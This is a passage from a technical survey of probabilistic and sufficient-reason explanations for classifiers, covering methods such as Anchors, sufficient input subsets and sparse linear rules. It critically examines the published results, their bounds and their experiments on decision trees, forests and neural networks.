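This guarantees the required probability, but a single pass does not guarantee local minimality, even with exact probabilities. Suppose the classifier is $X_1$ OR $X_2$, the input is (0, 1) and $\tau=0.7$. If the program tries to free feature 2 first, the probability drops to 0.5, so feature 2 stays. It then frees feature 1, because $X_2=1$ guarantees the label, and returns {2}. But the empty set has a probability of 0.75, so feature 2 could now be freed too. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would fix this and would take at most about $m^2/2$ estimates. For pure sets one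 pass is enough, because a feature that was necessary in a larger set is also necessary in a smaller one.

On decision trees, the procedure finds sets almost as small as those from an exact search. Izza and colleagues compared the two on eight datasets with $\tau=0.9$, and the average sizes never differed by more than 0.2 features. On the Adult income data, the locally minimal sets averaged 5.7 features and took 0.17 seconds to find, while the smallest sets averaged 5.6 and took 4.64 seconds. (The paper's text describes the exact method as faster, but the times in its table show the opposite.) The longest average time for the exact search was 16 seconds, so real trees can be much easier than the worst case.

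Izza and colleagues then tested random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 17 datasets with $\tau=0.95$. They used sampling and started from a pure set. The table gives averages for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Size of pure set | Size of reduced set | Probability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Parity | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
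| Adult | 12 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| German | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.97 | 5.40 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 0.96 | 6.59 |
| Soybean | 35 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 0.97 | 4.07 |

The reduction is largest where the pure sets are longest. For the ionosphere data, accepting about 4% less certainty cuts the set from 21 features to three. The parity data show almost no reduction, probably because a label that depends on whether a sum is odd stays uncertain until nearly every relevant feature is known.

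Starting from a pure set saves time but restricts the result to features in that set. Izza and colleagues also tried a larger starting set containing every feature that appears in some subset-minimal pure set. The final sets were usually similar in size, but on the twonorm dataset the average rose from 4.4 to 8.1 features. The result can therefore depend heavily on where the search starts and on the order in which it frees features.

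They used the approximate counter on binarized neural networks, whose weights and hidden values are limited to 1 and −1. Each network distinguished two handwritten digits, and $\tau$ was 0.99. Pure sets averaged 19 to 30 pixels and took about half a second to find. The reduced sets had 9 to 13 pixels but took 28 seconds to almost six minutes to find. For the digits 0 and 8, 11 of the 100 searches timed out. Allowing a 1% failure probability therefore cut most of the sets by more than half, but the search took roughly 60 to 700 times as long.

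### One set for everyone

Bassan and colleagues restored monotonicity by changing the question. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, they look for a single set of features to use for every input, like a bank that gives all its applicants the same form. The set qualifies if the label is preserved with probability at least $\tau$ on average. The average for a set $R$ is

$$v(R)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\Pr_z\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_R=x_R\big)\Big].$$

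Here $x$ is a random person and $z$ is another random person who gives the same answers to the questions in $R$. Take a group of people who share the answers $x_R$, and let $p_j$ be the share of them with label $j$. The first person has label $j$ with probability $p_j$, and so does the second, independently. They therefore both have label $j$ with probability $p_j^2$, and they have the same label with probability $\sum_j p_j^2$. Averaging over all groups gives

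$$v(R)=\mathbb E_{x_R}\Big[\sum_j \Pr\big(f=j\mid x_R\big)^2\Big].$$

Adding a question to the form splits each group into smaller groups, one per answer, and the old $p_j$ is the weighted average of the new ones. Squaring is a convex function, so the average of the squares is at least the square of the average. The sum therefore can't fall on average, and neither can $v$. The same argument shows that average entropy can't rise, and it holds for any distribution of the features.

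With two labels and a yes-or-no question, the gain within a group is $2q(1-q)(a-b)^2$, where $q$ is the share who answer "yes", and $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of label 1 after "yes" and "no". The averages below are for the classifier $X_1$ AND $X_2$ from the section on entropy, where $X_1$ is 1 with probability 0.1 and $X_2$ is 1 with probability 0.5.

| Features in the set | Calculation | Average |
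|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95² + 0.05² | 0.905 |
| X₂ | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.9² + 0.1²) | 0.91 |
| X₁ | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0.5² + 0.5²) | 0.95 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1 | 1 |

The average rises at every step, although learning that $X_1=1$ makes an individual's label much less certain.

Because $v$ never falls as features are added, deletion is reliable again. Bassan and colleagues repeatedly remove the feature whose loss lowers $v$ the least, and stop when any further removal would take $v$ below $\tau$. In the AND example at $\tau=0.94$, this procedure removes $X_2$ and stops at $\{X_1\}$, which is subset-minimal. The loop condition in the published pseudocode would stop one step too early here, but the proof gives the correct rule. There can be many subset-minimal sets. If the label is the majority answer to 11 fair yes-or-no questions, all sets of the same size have the same $v$, so with a suitable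 $\tau$ all 462 sets of six questions are subset-minimal.

### When the average is easy to compute

The whole search takes polynomial time if a program can compute $v$ in polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues show that this is possible for decision trees with independent features. The program goes through every pair of leaves with the same label. For each pair, it calculates the probability that two people with the same answers to the questions in $R$ end up at those leaves, and it adds up these probabilities. Arenas and colleagues proved that the corresponding problem for a single input is NP-hard.

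If the distribution is a finite dataset, the search is also fast for any classifier that makes predictions quickly, including neural networks. The program compares every pair of records that match on $R$ and counts how often their labels agree. For 10,000 records, this takes at most about 50 million comparisons per set.

However, this calculation can give high scores to features that merely identify people. If every record has a different income, each person matches only themselves, so $\{\text{income}\}$ gets a perfect average of 1 even if the classifier ignores income. A bank would have to group incomes into ranges, or test the chosen set on new records, before relying on the result, especially if its purpose is to collect less personal data.

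Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal set for a single input is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even when the dataset has only one record. Their proof fills in the withheld features with values from that record, which can create inputs that are not in the dataset. The fast algorithm for all inputs compares only existing records that match. Because the two results treat withheld features differently, the contrast between them is less direct than it looks.

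### Building a small set greedily

A subset-minimal set can still be much larger than the smallest one. Bassan and colleagues therefore also study a greedy method that starts with no features and keeps adding the one that raises $v$ the most. When the features are independent, $v$ is supermodular, meaning the gain from adding a feature never shrinks as the set grows. In the AND example, $X_2$ adds 0.005 to the empty set but 0.05 once $X_1$ is in the set. Supermodularity can fail when features are correlated. If the label is just $X_1$, a correlated feature $X_2$ raises $v$ by itself but adds nothing once $X_1$ is in the set.

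For independent features and a finite dataset, they state that the greedy set is larger than the smallest one by a factor of at most the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-\kappa}+\ln\frac{v(\text{all})}{\min_i v(\{i\})},\qquad
1-\kappa=\min_i\frac{v(\text{all})-v(\text{all without }i)}{v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)} .$$

The denominator in the second formula is how much a feature raises $v$ by itself. Bassan and colleagues first delete every feature for which this is 0, reasoning that it must be redundant. But when the label is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, neither bit raises $v$ by itself, while the two together raise it from 0.5 to 1. The deletion step would therefore remove both features that determine the label.

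Exclusive-or can also make a greedy search choose far more features than necessary. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two fair bits for 95% of people. For the other 5%, whom a separate yes-or-no feature identifies, it is the majority value of 101 other fair bits. The first two bits alone give an average of 0.951, so at $\tau=0.9$ the smallest set has two features. But each of the 101 bits gives a small gain from the start, so the greedy method adds all of them and the separate feature before it tries the first two bits, and ends up with 104 features.

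Making the two bits slightly uneven would give every feature a positive gain without changing this order. The greedy set would still be 52 times too large, and adding more minor bits to the 101 could increase that ratio without limit. Yet the stated bound would stay small, because supermodularity keeps the first term at 1 or below and, with two labels, the logarithm is at most 0.69. The bound therefore can't be correct as stated. The fraction that defines $\kappa$ may be upside down, since inverting it would give a large factor when features are useful only in combination.

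The assumptions also make a greedy method unnecessary. If the features in a finite dataset are exactly independent and none is constant, the dataset must contain every combination of their values. With 20 yes-or-no features, it must have at least 1,048,576 records. The 20 features also have exactly 1,048,576 subsets, so a program can try every subset in time polynomial in the number of records.

Bassan and colleagues have a second result on greedy search, for sets of features where redrawing their values at random changes the label often enough on average. If the features are independent, the gain from adding a feature now shrinks as the set grows. A classic theorem then implies that the greedy set is larger than the smallest such set by at most a factor of order $\ln|D|$, where $|D|$ is the number of records. Exhaustive search is possible here too, for the same reason.

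### What an average can hide

A set with $v(R)\ge\tau$ does limit the total number of changed decisions. Suppose the bank gives everyone in a group the group's most common label, which has probability $p_{\max}$. Since $\sum_j p_j^2 \le p_{\max}$, the full model would give a different label to at most a fraction $1-\tau$ of the whole population.

Those people may all be in one group. In the AND example, the set $\{X_1\}$ has an average of 0.95, yet for the tenth of the population with $X_1=1$, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With no features, the average is still 0.905, but a bank that always outputs label 0 would reject the 5% of applicants whom the full model approves.

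Raising $\tau$ to 0.99 removes the problem, but only by requiring both features from everyone, whereas MinDRel asks for $X_2$ only when $X_1=1$.

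## Black-box models: anchors, sufficient input subsets and sparse linear rules

Verifiers need a network's weights, and the exact methods for decision trees need the tree. A bank that rents a credit-scoring model may only be able to submit applications and read the labels. Some search methods need only these queries, so they work with any model, but their guarantees are weaker. A search that checks only some of the completions can't prove that a set is pure, and MinDRel's sampled test for neural networks has the same limitation.

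### Anchors

The best-known method of this kind was introduced in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). An anchor is a rule made of conditions that the input $x$ meets, such as "education is high school or lower". The rule's precision is the probability that the model predicts $f(x)$ for a random input that meets the conditions, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet them. If every condition fixes one feature at its exact value, an anchor with precision $\tau$ is a probabilistic sufficient reason. A condition that allows a range of values restricts the feature less and covers more inputs.

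*MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules, formally defines the goal as finding the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. The parameter $\eta$ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes a rule look better than it is.

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions.
2. Extend each rule on the current shortlist by one more condition, in every possible way.
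3. Estimate the precision of the new rules by sampling inputs that meet their conditions and querying the model.
4. Keep the best few as the new shortlist, and stop when one of them reaches $\tau$ with the required confidence.

Keeping several candidates at each step is called beam search. It makes the algorithm less likely to get stuck after one bad choice.

Step 3 uses most of the queries, so the algorithm doesn't sample every rule equally. A few dozen samples are enough to tell a precision of 0.60 from 0.95, but telling 0.94 from 0.95 takes thousands. This is a bandit problem, in which an algorithm has to find the best of several options with as few samples as possible. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) describes the standard implementation, which uses a bandit algorithm called KL-LUCB to repeatedly sample the most doubtful rule on the shortlist and the most promising rule outside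 it, until it can tell them apart. The default code also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because short rules usually cover more inputs. Finding the shortest rule was the original goal in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which describes an early version of the method.

In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people shown anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people shown linear explanations or no explanation.

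The confidence guarantee covers a rule's precision but not its size. The rule grows until its precision is high enough, which always happens eventually because a rule that fixes every feature has precision 1. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, show that the rule can grow much larger than necessary when the function is the exclusive-or of two features, where Anchors fails in the same way as MinDRel. With 100 features, a search that keeps one rule at a time and breaks ties at random would return about 35 conditions on average, although two are enough. The paper adds that beam search also fails on similar functions.

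The system in *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (2021) uses Anchors to explain to residents what a smart home has detected. If a rule has more than three features, the system mentions only the first three. The precision guarantee applies to the full rule, so it doesn't cover the shortened version that residents read.

### Sufficient input subsets

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) start with the full input and remove features. Their method needs the model's confidence in its label as well as the label. It replaces each removed feature with a mask, usually that feature's average value in the data. A set of features is a sufficient input subset if the model's confidence stays above a chosen threshold when all other features are masked. This tests the model on one artificial input, whereas a core feature set must keep its label for a large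 share of the possible completions.

The search has two stages. The first repeatedly masks the feature whose removal leaves the confidence highest, until every feature is masked. It continues even after the confidence drops below the threshold, because the confidence can rise again as more features are masked. The second stage starts from the fully masked input and restores features, last masked first, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

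The result is always locally minimal, meaning that no single feature can be dropped. Suppose the second stage stops at ten features, so the first nine it restored were not enough. When only these ten were left unmasked, the first stage masked the tenth because that left the confidence highest. Dropping any other feature would therefore leave the confidence at least as low, and the remaining nine would not be enough either.

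The algorithm then masks the set it has found and looks for another among the remaining features. It repeats this until the remaining features no longer support the decision. In one beer review, it found three separate groups of words that were each enough for a network to predict a good rating for aroma. Finding the first set for an image of 784 pixels takes about 308,000 evaluations of the model, but those within each round can run in parallel.

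Starting from the full input helps with features that matter only in combination. In the exclusive-or network from the section on neural networks, masking the irrelevant features doesn't change the score, so the algorithm masks them first. But masking the two relevant bits replaces each with its average, 0.5, a value no real person has. The network gives this input the same score as a person with label 1, so that person's decision seems to hold even when every feature is masked. Carter and colleagues treat such a decision as a default and return no set. For a person with label 0, the algorithm returns both bits. If masked features were filled in at random instead, both people would need both bits.

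They chose averages because sampling is slower and gives slightly different results each time. On the networks they tested, both approaches changed the predictions by about the same amount.

They also used the method to compare models. Of two networks that recognised handwritten digits about equally well, the convolutional one relied on short strokes from a small part of the digit, and the fully connected one relied on pixels from all over it. A set of pixels that was sufficient for one network was usually insufficient for the other. Human annotators had marked the sentences about aroma in the beer reviews, but those sentences alone often didn't preserve the network's prediction.

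### Meaningless pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the method to image classifiers in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They tested three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks made predictions with at least 99% confidence from subsets that averaged less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels. The table shows accuracy in percent when 95% of the pixels are masked.

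| Network | Full image | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Selected 5%, new network trained on such images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 |

Four people who tried to classify 100 of these images from only the selected 5% of each image were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people who see the full images.

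On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the network Inception v3 needed on average only 9% of an image's pixels to make a prediction with 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the border, away from the object. For a traffic light they were in the sky, and for a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation. They conclude from the last column of the table that the pixels contain real statistical patterns, which a new network can learn. However, the search uses the whole image and the predicted class to choose the pixels, so their positions may encode the prediction. The section on logistic regression described the same kind of leak in methods that select features with the full input available. A new network could learn to decode the positions, which would also fit another of their results. On the pixels selected with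 one ResNet18, that network was 94.8% accurate, but a second ResNet18, trained on full images in the same way, was only 25.8% accurate.

Leakage can't explain the main finding, that networks trained on full photographs make confident predictions from a few dozen pixels that mean nothing to people. But a mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so a network's confidence in it may not carry over to real photographs that share those pixels. So the subsets aren't necessarily core feature sets, and most of those that Bassan and colleagues checked with a verifier failed even their narrow test.

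A sufficient set shows what a model can base its decision on, and the model may be wrong to use it. If a network recognises traffic lights by the sky behind them, a faithful explanation must include the sky. Carter and colleagues warn that a method designed to prefer sensible-looking pixels would hide the problem. The networks had smaller sufficient sets for images they misclassified than for those they got right, so a small set isn't a sign of quality. A bank that collects as little data as possible should therefore check whether the applicants with the shortest forms are those for whom the model relies on a shortcut.

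Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing made the sets larger. It also raised ResNet20's accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92.5% to 91.0%.

### How the missing values are filled in

Anchors fills in the withheld features with random perturbations, and the sufficient input subsets method fills them in with averages. Neither method accounts for which values tend to occur together. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) first learn the feature distribution from data with a probabilistic circuit. This kind of model can compute the exact probability of any partial set of values and quickly sample the missing values given the known ones.

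Their method also sets a limit $k$ on the number of features instead of a success level. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen label, the method looks for the set $R$ that solves

$$\max_{|R|\le k}\ \mathbb E\big[p(X_U,x_R)\mid x_R\big].$$

This is the average of the classifier's output over realistic completions. If several sets tie, the method selects the one whose values are most common. A beam search builds the set one feature at a time.

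Wang and colleagues use the average because, for some classifiers such as decision forests, a program can compute it exactly and quickly. The probability of keeping the label is much harder to compute, but the average gives a lower bound on it:

$$\Pr\big(f(X_U,x_R)=f(x)\mid x_R\big)\ >\ \frac{E-t}{u-t},$$

where $E$ is the average, $t$ is the decision threshold and $u$ is the highest output possible with $R$ fixed. The reason is that completions that change the label contribute less than $t$ each, and the others at most $u$. With $E=0.9$, $t=0.5$ and $u=1$, the label holds with probability above 0.8.

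Maximising the average doesn't always maximise this probability. One set might give an output of 0.7 for every completion, and another might give 1.0 for 60% of completions and 0.4 for the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.76, but it keeps the label for only 60% of completions, while the first keeps it for all of them.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with Anchors on images of the digits 3 and 5, using a decision forest as the classifier and a precision target of 0.95 for Anchors. When they drew 10,000 completions of each explanation from the circuit, the anchors kept the label with an average probability of only 0.66. Their method's sets reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten pixels. Anchors took 454 seconds per image, while their method took 45 seconds for sets of equal size, though it ran on 16 threads.

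The comparison favours the new method because it scores explanations with the same circuit that the method optimised for. It still shows that a precision guarantee is of little use outside the distribution used for sampling. The difference disappeared on the Adult income data, which has fewer features. Anchors there averaged 2.0 features with a probability of 0.98, and sets of similar size from the new method reached 0.97. Sets that guarantee the label needed 4.3 of the 11 features on average.

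### A size guarantee for typical inputs

Blanc and colleagues designed a method that does limit the size of its sets, for yes-or-no features that are independent and evenly distributed. They compare the size with the average certificate complexity of the classifier. A certificate is a pure set for one input, and

$$C(f)=\mathbb E_x\big[\text{size of the smallest pure set for }x\big].$$

The three-question classifier in the section on yes-or-no features has an average certificate complexity of 1.5, and the exclusive-or of two features has 2, however many irrelevant features there are. The average can be far below the worst case. If a bank approves only applicants who answer "yes" to all of ten questions, the worst case is 10, but the average is about 1.01, because almost all applicants answer "no" at least once, and a single "no" is enough to fix the rejection.

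The theorem allows the method to fail on a fraction $\eta$ of inputs. For the rest, the method returns a set that keeps the label with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the set's size is at most a polynomial in $C(f)$, $1/\delta$ and $1/\eta$. The total number of features doesn't appear in this bound. The worst-case hardness results don't rule this out, because the method may fail on some inputs and doesn't have to find the smallest set for any given input.

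The method relies on a decision tree that approximates the model. An input's path through a tree of depth $k$ tests at most $k$ features, and those features completely fix the tree's output. Suppose the tree disagrees with the model on at most a fraction $\delta\eta/2$ of inputs. Then the leaves where they disagree more than $\delta/2$ of the time contain at most a fraction $\eta$ of inputs. For nearly all other inputs, the features on the path also fix the model's label with high probability.

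Such a tree may be far too large to build, since one of depth 30 can have a billion leaves. But explaining one input requires just the 30 tests on its path, so the algorithm works out only those. This is called implicit learning. At each step, the algorithm chooses the feature that most reduces noise sensitivity, the probability that the label changes when each feature is redrawn at random with a small probability.

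In the exclusive-or example, redrawing each feature with probability 0.1 changes the label 9.5% of the time. Fixing one of the two relevant features lowers this to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it at 9.5%. The algorithm therefore picks a relevant feature immediately, whereas the features would tie under Anchors. At the end, the algorithm samples completions to check the set and returns nothing if the check fails.

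The size bound is only of theoretical interest. With $C(f)=2$ and $\delta=\eta=0.1$, the proof gives a limit of more than $10^{50}$ features, ignoring constants. The algorithm also follows every path to the same depth, so easy cases get sets as large as any others.

Each test on the path depends only on the answers to earlier tests. This would be useful for disclosure, because a bank could ask the same questions without having the full input. Anchors and the masking method don't allow this because they use all the feature values from the start. Since the bank wouldn't know $f(x)$, it would have to replace the final check with the test for a core feature set.

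*A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) uses the same kind of implicit tree for a related problem, finding a small change to an input that flips its label. It covers only monotone models and measures their complexity by the largest certificate that any input needs, instead of the average.

### Sparse linear rules

Koriche and colleagues also fix the number of features, but use a weighted rule instead of a set. Their method, first presented in 2025 and extended in 2026, covers models that predict numbers as well as labels. In one of their examples, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. A set would list only her debt ratio and credit history, whereas the weighted rule also shows that her low debt ratio lowers the rate by 3 points and her short credit history raises it by 11.

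Features take the values −1 and 1, and so do the labels of a two-label classifier. A rule is a list of weights $w$, of which at most $k$ are not zero. (One of them can belong to a constant term.) The rule must satisfy the anchoring condition

$$w\cdot x=f(x),$$

so that it reproduces the model's output exactly for the input it explains. It applies to every input $z$ with the same total, $w\cdot z=w\cdot x$. All inputs that share $x$'s values on the weighted features have this total. Others can have it too, if their differences cancel out. For instance, with two features of equal weight and the values 1 and −1 in $x$, an input with −1 and 1 has the same total.

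The relevance error is the quantity to minimise. For a classifier, it is the probability that an input covered by the rule has a different label from $x$, which corresponds to $\delta$. It is as hard to minimise for neural networks as the set version of the problem, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error instead:

$$F(w)=\mathbb E_z\Big[\tfrac14\big(w\cdot z-f(z)\big)^2\Big].$$

This measures how well the rule predicts the model's output for random neighbours of $x$. Each feature of a neighbour keeps its value from $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, independently of the others. This probability is 50% at $\sigma=0$ and 88% at $\sigma=2$.

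For any anchored rule with at most $k$ weights, the relevance error is at most

$$(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\,F(w).$$

The proof uses the fact that every input covered by the rule has $w\cdot z=f(x)$, so the two errors measure the same difference on those inputs. The contribution of these inputs to $F$ can't exceed $F$ itself. Dividing that contribution by their total probability gives the average over the covered inputs. This probability is at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$, the chance of matching $x$ on $k$ features.

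| σ | Chance that a feature keeps its value | Factor at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.3 |

The factor shrinks as $\sigma$ grows, but the guarantee then covers a narrower range of inputs around $x$. With 42 features, a neighbour differs from $x$ in 21 of them on average at $\sigma=0$, and in 5 at $\sigma=2$. A low error at $\sigma=2$ means the rule works for people nearly identical to the applicant, while a core feature set has to work for everyone who shares the revealed values.

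### Two solvers, and how they compare with LIME and MAPLE

To find the weights, both of Koriche and colleagues' solvers sample neighbours and query the model on each. The exact solver uses mixed-integer programming, with an on/off variable for each feature to enforce the limit of $k$ features. The faster one, iterative hard thresholding, starts with only a constant term. It adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, then moves to the nearest rule that has at most $k$ weights and satisfies the anchoring condition. It repeats these two steps thousands of times.

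The fast solver also has a guarantee, but at $k=5$ and $\sigma=1$ it allows a fidelity error up to about 516 times the best possible. In practice, across 16 datasets, the fast solver's average error was never more than 6% above the exact solver's. It took at most 0.14 seconds per explanation on a graphics processor. Within its limit of 120 seconds, the exact solver proved its answer optimal for every input with up to 69 features, but for only 2 of the 60 inputs with 149 or more.

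The experiments compared these solvers with LIME and MAPLE, two popular methods that also fit a linear function to a model's behaviour near one input. LIME selects a few features for this function. MAPLE doesn't limit the number of features, and it uses a random forest to determine which examples count as near. The models were neural networks, and the experiments used $k=5$, $\sigma=1$, 5,000 samples and ten inputs per dataset. LIME broke the anchoring condition on all 160 inputs. MAPLE broke it on 84% of them and often used far more than five features, so the comparison of relevance errors below excludes it.

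| Dataset | Yes-or-no features | Exact solver | Fast solver | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 17 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 20 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.137 |
| Adult income | 42 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.225 | 0.228 | 0.405 |
| Speed dating | 180 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.257 |
| Musk | 644 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.133 |

LIME often had a lower fidelity error than the exact solver because it did not have to satisfy the anchoring condition. Its relevance error was higher than the solver's on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other.

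These relevance errors are much lower than the bound. On the Adult income data, the exact solver's fidelity error of 0.152 gives a bound of 0.73, while the measured relevance error was 0.094. The average bound was above 0.5 on all eight classification datasets, which is too weak to guarantee that most covered inputs keep the label. The sampled relevance error is therefore more useful to someone who needs a particular $\delta$. Five weights were enough for an average error below 0.1 on five of the eight datasets.

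The extra flexibility of weighted rules probably matters little for classifiers. Weights fitted to random samples will rarely cancel exactly, and unless they do, a rule covers only the inputs that match $x$ on its features. The relevance error then depends on which features the solver chose, as it does for an ordinary set. The weights are more useful for numerical predictions, where a reader wants to know how much each feature contributed.

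The way the method fills in missing values is a bigger weakness. Koriche and colleagues split each numerical feature into four ranges and use one yes-or-no feature per range. To generate neighbours, the method changes each of these independently, so a neighbour can have two incomes at once, or none. At $\sigma=1$, this happens to any given numerical feature in about 60% of neighbours. The California housing data has eight such features, so fewer than one neighbour in a thousand describes a possible place. Both error measures are therefore computed mostly on inputs that can't exist. Sampling from a learned distribution, as Wang and colleagues do, would avoid this, but the proof of the bound relies on the features being sampled independently.

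### Language models as the searcher

In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a language model searches for a subset-minimal pure set, meaning a set of features that guarantees the decision and has no smaller subset that also does. The model receives an input, the decision, and the names and possible values of the features, but not the rule behind the decision. It can propose a set to an exact checker, which reports whether the set guarantees the decision. Some of the small models in the study learned from transcripts in which two larger models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, reached a correct answer.

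Dropping features one at a time, as the verifier-based methods do, solves this task with one check per feature, so finding such a set doesn't require a language model. The experiment therefore tests whether small language models can learn a reliable search procedure.
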